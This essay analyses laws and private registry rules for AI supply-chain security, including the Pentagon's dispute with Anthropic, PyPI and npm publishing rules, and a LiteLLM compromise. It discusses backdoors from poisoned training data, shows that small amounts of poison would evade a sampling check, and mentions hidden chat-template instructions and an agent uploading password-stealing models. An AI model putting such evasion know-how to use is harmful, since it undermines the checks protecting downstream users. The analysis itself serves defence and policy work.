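Defence contractors may soon face stricter rules. The defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to build that framework into its procurement rules. The framework must cover risks such as data poisoning and tampering. A contractor has to comply only once the requirements appear in its contract.

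California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

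The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law therefore has all four parts of an enforceable standard, but developers largely set their own requirements, so one that promises little can comply easily. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

No federal law imposes comparable duties on AI developers in general. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. It has not passed, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

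### Excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk

The US government can bar a supplier from its systems even if that supplier has broken no security rule. Two statutes give the Pentagon this power, and in March 2026 it used both against Anthropic. The first, enacted in 2011, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the law firm Jones Walker describes it as the narrower of the two. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" and includes anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

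The dispute began when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon argued in a four-page memorandum that this amounted to an "operational veto" over the military. An official also warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The government later stopped relying on that claim and argued that the company might poison a future update. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and suggested that the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

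Anthropic said it had an open disagreement with the Pentagon about a contract. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said that it could not access its models once they were running in national security systems, and that the Pentagon and its main contractors tested each new model before using it.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the 2011 statute was directed at "covert acts or hacks", not public positions on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The statute allows a designation only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that officials had considered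 any. The rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from the official who was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, which considered only the 2018 statute, reached the opposite result in September. It deferred more to the Pentagon on national security and held that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive. The majority wrote that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into a supply chain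 risk.

Huamani reports that, for now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Morse thinks the full appeals court will probably grant Anthropic's request for a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The exclusion power has a severe consequence but sets no security standard that a supplier can meet in advance. Anthropic had already passed the government's ordinary checks, including an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance and the highest level of certification for unclassified cloud services. The Pentagon's remaining fear is realistic in one respect, since testing can't rule out a hidden change in an update, but this is true of every AI supplier. The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's open insistence on restrictions was enough to distinguish it from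 other suppliers.

### Britain, China and international guidance

The security agencies' joint guidance of March 2026 covers AI supply chains more directly than most of these laws, but it is voluntary. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is also voluntary. One of its 13 principles is to secure the supply chain. Under the code, developers should also publish hashes of model components and record where they obtained public training data.

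ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the British code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers can cite the standard in contracts, but following it does not give developers a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only a standard listed for that purpose can do so.

Governments are also trying to agree on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. In 2025 a G7 working group led by the German and Italian cybersecurity agencies published an outline that covers models and datasets as well as software. A shared format would make the lists easier to compare, but it would not require anyone to produce them.

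China has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register with the authorities, who can order a service to stop. A 2024 technical document that providers use to prepare for registration requires third-party base models to be registered too, and has providers check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand.

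These rules have all four parts of an enforceable standard, but the test mainly checks for prohibited content and would probably miss a small amount of poison. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the data. A random sample of 4,000 similar documents would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. China has announced further AI legislation, but it is not yet binding.

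### Status in December 2026

| Instrument | Requirement | Test | Inspector | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Protect high-risk systems from poisoning and other attacks | Standard in preparation | National authorities | Fine | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate security for the most capable models | No fixed level | AI Office | Fine | Binding |
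| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Early warning within 24 hours | Whether the report was on time | National authorities | Fine, apparently from December 2027 | Binding |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Secure design, updates, bill of materials | Assessment against the Act's requirements | National authorities | Fine | Applies from December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | A product as safe as people may expect | A court's judgement | Nobody in advance | Damages | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
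| NIS2 Directive | Manage risks from direct suppliers | Whether measures suit the risk | National authorities | Fine | Binding through national laws |
| US supplier attestations | Follow secure development practices | Mostly the supplier's word | The buying agency | Lost sales | Optional for each agency |
| US defence AI framework | Protect AI that the Pentagon buys | Depends on the contract | The Pentagon | Depends on the contract | Binds contractors only through contracts |
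| California's frontier AI law | Publish and follow a security framework | The developer's own framework | Attorney general | Penalty of up to $1 million | Binding |
| US exclusion powers | None that a supplier can meet in advance | Officials' judgement | The Pentagon | Exclusion | Upheld under the 2018 statute, rejected under the 2011 one |
| NIST profiles, joint guidance, UK code, ETSI standard | Recommended precautions | Varies | Nobody, unless a contract names one | None, unless a contract sets one | Voluntary |
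| China's generative AI rules | Lawful data and models, registration | Sampling and security assessment | Chinese regulators | Suspension of the service | Binding |

### What nobody has to do

None of these rules requires a developer to prove how it made the weights it publishes, or even to sign them. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including its main sources. But the summary has no cryptographic link to the model file, so a user can't check that those sources produced those weights.

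Volunteers who alter models have even fewer duties. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Quantizing a model uses far less. The makers of most GGUF files on Hugging Face therefore don't have to document what they changed, although many companies run their copies instead of the originals.

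Registries have no specific duty to compare popular models with their publishers' hashes, trace a bad model's derivatives or warn everyone who downloaded it. Registries of agent skills have no such duties either. Hugging Face and PyPI scan uploads and remove malicious files largely by choice. Providers of models behind an API don't have to give customers a way to verify which weights produced an answer.

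## Whether security is possible without enforceable standards

The gaps in current law matter most if nothing else can make suppliers take precautions. Pessimists think nothing else can, and their argument comes from economics:

1. The people who could prevent a compromise do not bear most of its cost.
2. Buyers cannot see how secure a component is.
3. Suppliers therefore spend too little on security.
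4. Only enforceable standards can correct this.
5. The AI supply chain will therefore stay insecure until such standards exist.

The claims about cost, hidden quality and spending are mostly correct. Whether only enforceable standards can help depends on whether private rules count as enforceable standards.

### Who pays for a compromise

Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers when they fail. In their example of cash machine fraud, American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks usually got away with insisting that their machines were secure. The British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness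 among British bank staff, who knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

AI components have a similar problem. Wired-Gov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) reports that a handful of hijacked packages led to the compromise of up to 25,000 projects in the Shai-Hulud attacks. Most of the cleanup therefore fell to people who had made no mistake. LiteLLM's users also had to replace their keys because the company had forgotten to revoke one of its own.

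Suppose a $100,000 security project would cut a supplier's risk of a compromise by five percentage points, and a compromise would cost the supplier $1 million and its users $20 million. On average, the project would save the supplier and its users a total of $1.05 million, but the supplier's share would be only $50,000, so it would lose money on the project.

Suppliers do bear some of the losses. LiteLLM had to stop releasing software, pay for investigations and win back its customers' trust. Large companies that depend on free software also sometimes pay to protect it. Google's open-source security team sponsored 4,000 hardware login keys for maintainers of PyPI's most popular projects (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*). LiteLLM reports that the security company Trail of Bits has looked for vulnerabilities in its code under a programme run with OpenAI. But this help mostly goes to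 well-known projects, and an attacker can use an obscure one instead.

### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how hidden quality can destroy a market. In his example, the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows x. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. To a buyer, the average car is therefore worth

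1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

This is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys a car.

Anderson and Moore argue that software buyers won't pay extra for security they can't measure, so vendors have little reason to invest in it. They add that often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is. This is especially true of model weights, because a developer may know no more than its customers about a poisoned web page in its training data.

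Akerlof's used-car market still works if neither buyers nor sellers can tell good cars from bad, because owners of good cars then have no reason to hold them back. Backdoors that neither developers nor customers can detect therefore need not destroy the market for models, and they clearly haven't. They still weaken the reward for being careful, because a developer that screens its training data more thoroughly makes models safer on average, but customers can't tell that its own model is safer.

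Akerlof also describes private remedies, such as guarantees and brand names. If a branded product disappoints buyers, they can retaliate by no longer buying from that company. Well-known AI developers therefore have a strong reason to prevent failures that customers will notice, but a weaker reason to prevent a backdoor that may never be discovered.

Buyers can see some signs of care, such as a safe file format or a signature, but may read too much into them. One example is Trusted Publishing, PyPI's system of short-lived publishing tokens. Woodruff, who worked on it, explains in *You shouldn't trust trusted publishing* that it shows which release pipeline may publish a project, not whether the package is safe.

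### Whether suppliers spend too little

A supply chain with many dependencies gives each supplier another reason to underspend on security. Anderson and Moore compare this kind of security to a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the city's safety depends on the laziest family.

The reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus assembled contains 11,508 packages. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of shipping malware in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be

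1 − 0.9999^11,508 ≈ 68%

If one supplier halves its own risk, this figure barely changes, so its customers would hardly benefit from the expense. Halving the risk of every package would reduce the figure to about 44%. A rule that applies to every supplier can therefore achieve more than the same effort by a few careful ones.

PyPI looks underfunded for the number of people who rely on it. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that it has only one full-time safety engineer, who works with a few volunteers. PyPI still does well, handling more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). In March, it stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions even faster, but many people had already downloaded them.

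Spending too little on security is only part of the problem, since British banks spent more on it than American ones and did worse. LiteLLM also put a lot of work into security after March, but then left a leaked key active and gave an experimental system an owner's token. Suppliers can therefore spend heavily on security and still neglect the weaknesses that matter most.

### Private rules with consequences

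PyPI has required two-factor login for every account since 1 January 2024, and users who don't set it up can't upload files. The rule has all four parts of an enforceable standard, including an inspector (PyPI) and a consequence (loss of access), but no law required it. Private rules like this support the pessimists' claim that only enforceable standards work if they count as enforceable standards, but PyPI's rule is evidence against the claim if the pessimists mean that only a law will work.

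The best measurements come from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how often people signed their uploads in 2023. The table adds figures from other sources on logins and publishing.

| Measure | Compulsory? | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on Maven Central, a Java registry | Yes | 97.1% of files |
| Signatures on Docker Hub, a container registry | No, but it provides a signing tool | 1.0% of images |
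| Signatures on PyPI | No, and PyPI withdrew the feature in May 2023 | 0.2% of files |
| Signatures on Hugging Face | No | 0.1% of changes |
| Two-factor login on GitHub | Yes, for people who contribute code | About 95% |
| Trusted Publishing on PyPI | No | Over 25% of uploads by October 2025 |
| Phishing-resistant login on PyPI | No | 52% of active users |

Advice and news of attacks had much less effect on signing than rules did. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no discernible change in signing after the SolarWinds attack, the executive order that followed it, or NIST's guidance. A 2019 attack on Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but even that made little difference to signing there.

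The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, before the period studied, so there is no data on its users' behaviour before the rule. The executive order was also aimed at companies selling to the US government, not at volunteers. But a gap between 97% and 1% is probably too large for differences between groups of developers to explain.

Maven Central requires developers to sign their packages, but about a quarter of the signatures there failed verification, most often because the key had expired. Many of those keys were still valid when the developer signed, so the figure overstates the number of mistakes. Docker Hub's tool checks each signature as it creates it, and the researchers found no invalid ones there. A registry would probably do best to require signing and provide a tool that makes it easy.

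Compulsory two-factor login has also been less disruptive than many people feared. IT Brew's *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* (2024) reports few setbacks. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) says that support requests about two-factor login fell by a third, which the company credits to preparation before the change.

Voluntary measures spread more slowly. According to a talk at Open Source Summit North America (2026), Trusted Publishing accounted for about 10% of PyPI uploads in February 2024 and over 25% in October 2025. If that share kept growing by 15 percentage points every 20 months, it would take more than eight years to reach 100%.

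These figures don't measure how many attacks the rules prevented. LiteLLM's maintainers had two-factor login in March, but the attackers got around it with a stolen publishing token.

GitHub, which runs the npm registry, has been closing that loophole. After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, it announced in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that npm would accept releases only from a maintainer who logs in with two factors, with a token that lasts no more than seven days, or through Trusted Publishing. GitHub permanently revoked all the older "classic" tokens on 9 December 2025. By January 2027, tokens that bypass two-factor login will no longer be able to publish directly, according to Akeyless (2026), which sells tools for managing such secrets. Around the same time as these changes, the EU postponed the AI Act's rule on supply chain attacks.

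Registries sometimes add protections before an attack happens. PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, although it knew of no attacker who had added files to old releases, according to Seth Larson of PyPI in Willison (2026), *A quote from Seth Larson*.

### Card rules, contracts and insurance

Private rules can be strict when one group controls access to something everybody needs. A shop that wants to accept cards needs a contract with a bank in the card network, so the networks can impose security rules through the banks. Anderson and Moore mention standards for shop card terminals that set a minimum cost for various ways of breaking into them, and a terminal fails if breaking into it costs less than that.

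Card networks can also decide who pays for fraud. Since October 2015, the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in American shops has generally fallen on whichever side had not adopted chip technology, the shop's or the card issuer's. This gave both sides a reason to adopt it. No organisation has that kind of power over AI, because anyone can download an open model and run it without a contract.

Purchasing contracts work best for a large customer with a few direct suppliers. A company can demand audit rights from the firm that sells it a chatbot, but it has no contract with the volunteer who maintains a package three steps further up the supply chain. The company could make its supplier responsible for everything in the product, but a small supplier could not pay for the damage from a large-scale compromise.

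Insurers could charge careful companies less, and so reward security that customers can't see. But insurance is least reliable for the most damaging compromises. Anderson and Moore explain that insurers dislike risks that affect many customers at once, since one worm can produce thousands of claims in a week. A popular AI component creates this kind of risk. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks.

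### Where private rules fall short

A company that runs a registry may not want a strict rule. Anderson and Moore observe that companies building a dominant platform often neglect security at first, because security makes work harder for the people whose products attract users. Hugging Face depends on people uploading models. If it had refused unsigned changes in 2023, it would have rejected 99.9% of all changes. It warns users about suspicious models but leaves many of them available.

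Developers can also leave a platform that enforces a security standard. When PyPI announced compulsory two-factor login for its most downloaded projects in 2022, one developer deleted his popular package and republished it so that it would lose its "critical" status, according to SoS-VO's *PyPI Mandates 2FA for Critical Projects, Developer Pushes Back*. PyPI (2023) acknowledges that others decided to distribute their code elsewhere. It extended the rule to all maintainers anyway, reasoning that an attacker needs to compromise only one of a user's dependencies. The losses seem to have been small, since developers created more than 130,000 new PyPI projects in 2025.

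A model registry might lose more users than a package registry, because models are easier to move than packages. Python's installer looks for packages on PyPI by default, and packages refer to each other by name. A model is mostly one large file that people can download from anywhere.

Strict rules can also favour large platforms. In *New OIDC providers for Trusted Publishing*, a discussion among Python developers, a maintainer of dozens of packages wanted to move from GitHub to Codeberg, a smaller code-hosting site. PyPI did not accept Codeberg for Trusted Publishing, so he would have had to use a permanent token covering all his packages, the kind of token Trusted Publishing is meant to replace. Akerlof warned that private institutions dealing with hidden quality can concentrate power. A maintainer who thinks a registry's rule is unfair has few ways to challenge it.

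The most serious gap is that registries control only what passes through them. They can't inspect how a developer trained a model, and they have no role when a provider offers its own model through an API. Only customers or governments can impose rules there.

### Rules without a test

Some sceptics of regulation reverse the pessimists' argument. A standard can't be enforced until there is a test for what it requires, and no test can show that a model's weights are free of backdoors. On this view, passing a law before such a test exists would be a mistake, because inspectors would have to guess who had broken it.

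This is a good objection to a law that bans backdoors, but not to rules about how developers work. Food inspectors check refrigerators and handwashing without testing every meal. Aviation authorities license mechanics and inspect maintenance records as well as approving the design of aircraft. An AI inspector could check whether two people approve each change to the training data, whether the log of those changes is protected, and whether the developer keeps clean checkpoints.

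The usual objection is that such rules produce paperwork instead of security. The US attestation scheme, for example, mostly relied on the supplier's own word. Anderson and Moore cite a study of websites that had paid for a certificate of trustworthiness. About 8% of the sites certified by one large vendor were malicious, compared with 3% of all websites, probably because dubious companies had more to gain from a certificate. In another paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), they also claim that badly run schemes can approve products that are less secure than randomly chosen ones.

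This evidence counts against schemes that rely on the supplier's word or let suppliers choose a lenient auditor, but much less against rules that software can apply to every release. For example, PyPI (2026) has been adding automatic checks that reject badly formed packages without requiring maintainers to sign a statement.

AI training is harder to regulate than food or aviation because its failures are harder to see. When diners fall ill or an aircraft crashes, investigators can find out what went wrong and improve the rules. If nobody notices a backdoor, they can't learn from it, so a regulator could enforce a useless rule for years. Inspectors could get some of that feedback by trying, with management's permission, to slip harmless marked examples into a developer's training data and seeing whether the controls stop them. This would test the process without requiring anyone to prove that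 the finished model has no backdoors.

### If the best standards had been law in October 2026

If every widely recommended standard for publishing software had been law when the attacker entered LiteLLM's systems on 10 October 2026, LiteLLM would have been legally required to meet several standards it already met voluntarily, according to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*.

| Legal requirement | Did LiteLLM already meet it? | Effect on the attack |
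|---|---|---|
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Yes | None |
| Signed container images | Yes | None |
| Separate testing and release | Yes | None |
| Revoking exposed keys | No | Would have stopped it, if followed |
| Narrow permissions for automated systems | No | Would have stopped it, if followed |
| Human approval controlled by the registry | No | Would probably have stopped it |

A law requiring the measures LiteLLM already had would have changed nothing. The requirements on keys and permissions would have mattered only if the law had made LiteLLM follow them. The company left the leaked key active by mistake, and the threat of a fine might have prompted a second check. It might also have made managers think harder about giving AI agents an owner's token.

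An inspector would probably have come too late or missed the problem. The key was exposed for 136 days before the attacker used it, so an inspector who visited once a year on a random date would have had a 37% chance of coming during that time. If the inspector then checked one key in ten, the overall chance of finding this one would have been less than 4%.

Registry-controlled approval is more promising because it doesn't depend on an inspection. Since May, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds a new release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login (The Hacker News, *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks*, 2026). If PyPI had required this, the attacker's stolen GitHub tokens would not have been enough to publish the malicious version. An engineer might still have approved it by mistake, especially in a week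 when LiteLLM was releasing more often than usual.

The law would therefore probably have stopped the October release only if it had included this last requirement, which PyPI could introduce without a law.

### If registries refused unsigned and code-running models

Suppose there is no law, but every large registry refuses any model that lacks a valid signature or can run code when loaded.

| Attack | What happens |
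|---|---|
| Malicious pickle files and custom loading code | Blocked |
| Replacing a well-known model with a stolen upload token | Blocked if the registry requires the publisher's usual signature |
| Malicious model from a new account | Remains, because the attacker can sign it |
| Hidden instructions in a chat template | Remain unless the registry treats templates as code |
| Backdoor learned from poisoned data | Remains |
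| Takeover of the publisher's release pipeline | Remains |
| Hijacked packages, agent skills and tool servers | Remain |
| Secret changes to a model behind an API | Remain |

The signature rule would help only if the registry linked each model to a particular signer. Otherwise, someone who stole an upload token for a famous model could sign the altered file under a new identity. Even a strict rule would not keep out a malicious newcomer. The ARTEX agent, for example, could have signed its password-stealing models as easily as it uploaded them.

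A strict registry might ban chat templates because they are code, but most chat models need one. It could instead accept only templates from an approved list, but this would hold back developers whose models need a new template.

The ban on loading code would also move some of the risk to package registries. Developers of unusual models would have to publish that code as a package, and attackers could publish malicious ones. This would still be an improvement, because registries are better at removing malware and users could pin the version.

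These rules would stop many of the attacks criminals have tried on people who download models, but they would do little against a patient attacker who wants to put a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model can have a genuine signature and run no code when loaded.

### What "secured" means

Whether the pessimists are right also depends on what they mean by a secure supply chain. If they mean one that is never compromised, it won't exist with or without enforceable standards. With thousands of packages in one product, somebody will eventually lose a key, and no inspector can rule out a hidden backdoor.

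A more realistic goal is a supply chain in which compromises happen but stay small. For packages, private rules could probably achieve much of this, because registries control who can publish, can apply a rule to everyone at once, and have tightened their rules faster than legislators have tightened the law. The evidence supports the pessimists' view that advice isn't enough, but not their view that legislation is necessary.

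Private rules offer much less protection against a large compromise of model weights. The most dangerous changes would happen during training, which registries don't control and customers can't see. A law could require precautions at that stage and give inspectors access, which would make tampering harder but could not rule it out.

A supply chain can also count as secure if people can recover when something goes wrong. The case for a law is strongest for this kind of security, because the requirements are easy to test and suppliers have little reason to meet them voluntarily. An inspector can ask a company to replace all its keys within a day, restore a clean checkpoint, or list everyone who downloaded a particular model. The supplier pays for the preparation and has to admit its mistake, but most of the benefit goes to other people.

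Good records helped with recovery after the attack on the AI package Ultralytics. Investigators could trace what the attackers had done because the project used Trusted Publishing and signed attestations, according to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. Ultralytics had adopted both voluntarily. No rule requires the publisher of a widely used model to keep comparable records or warn the people who built on it.
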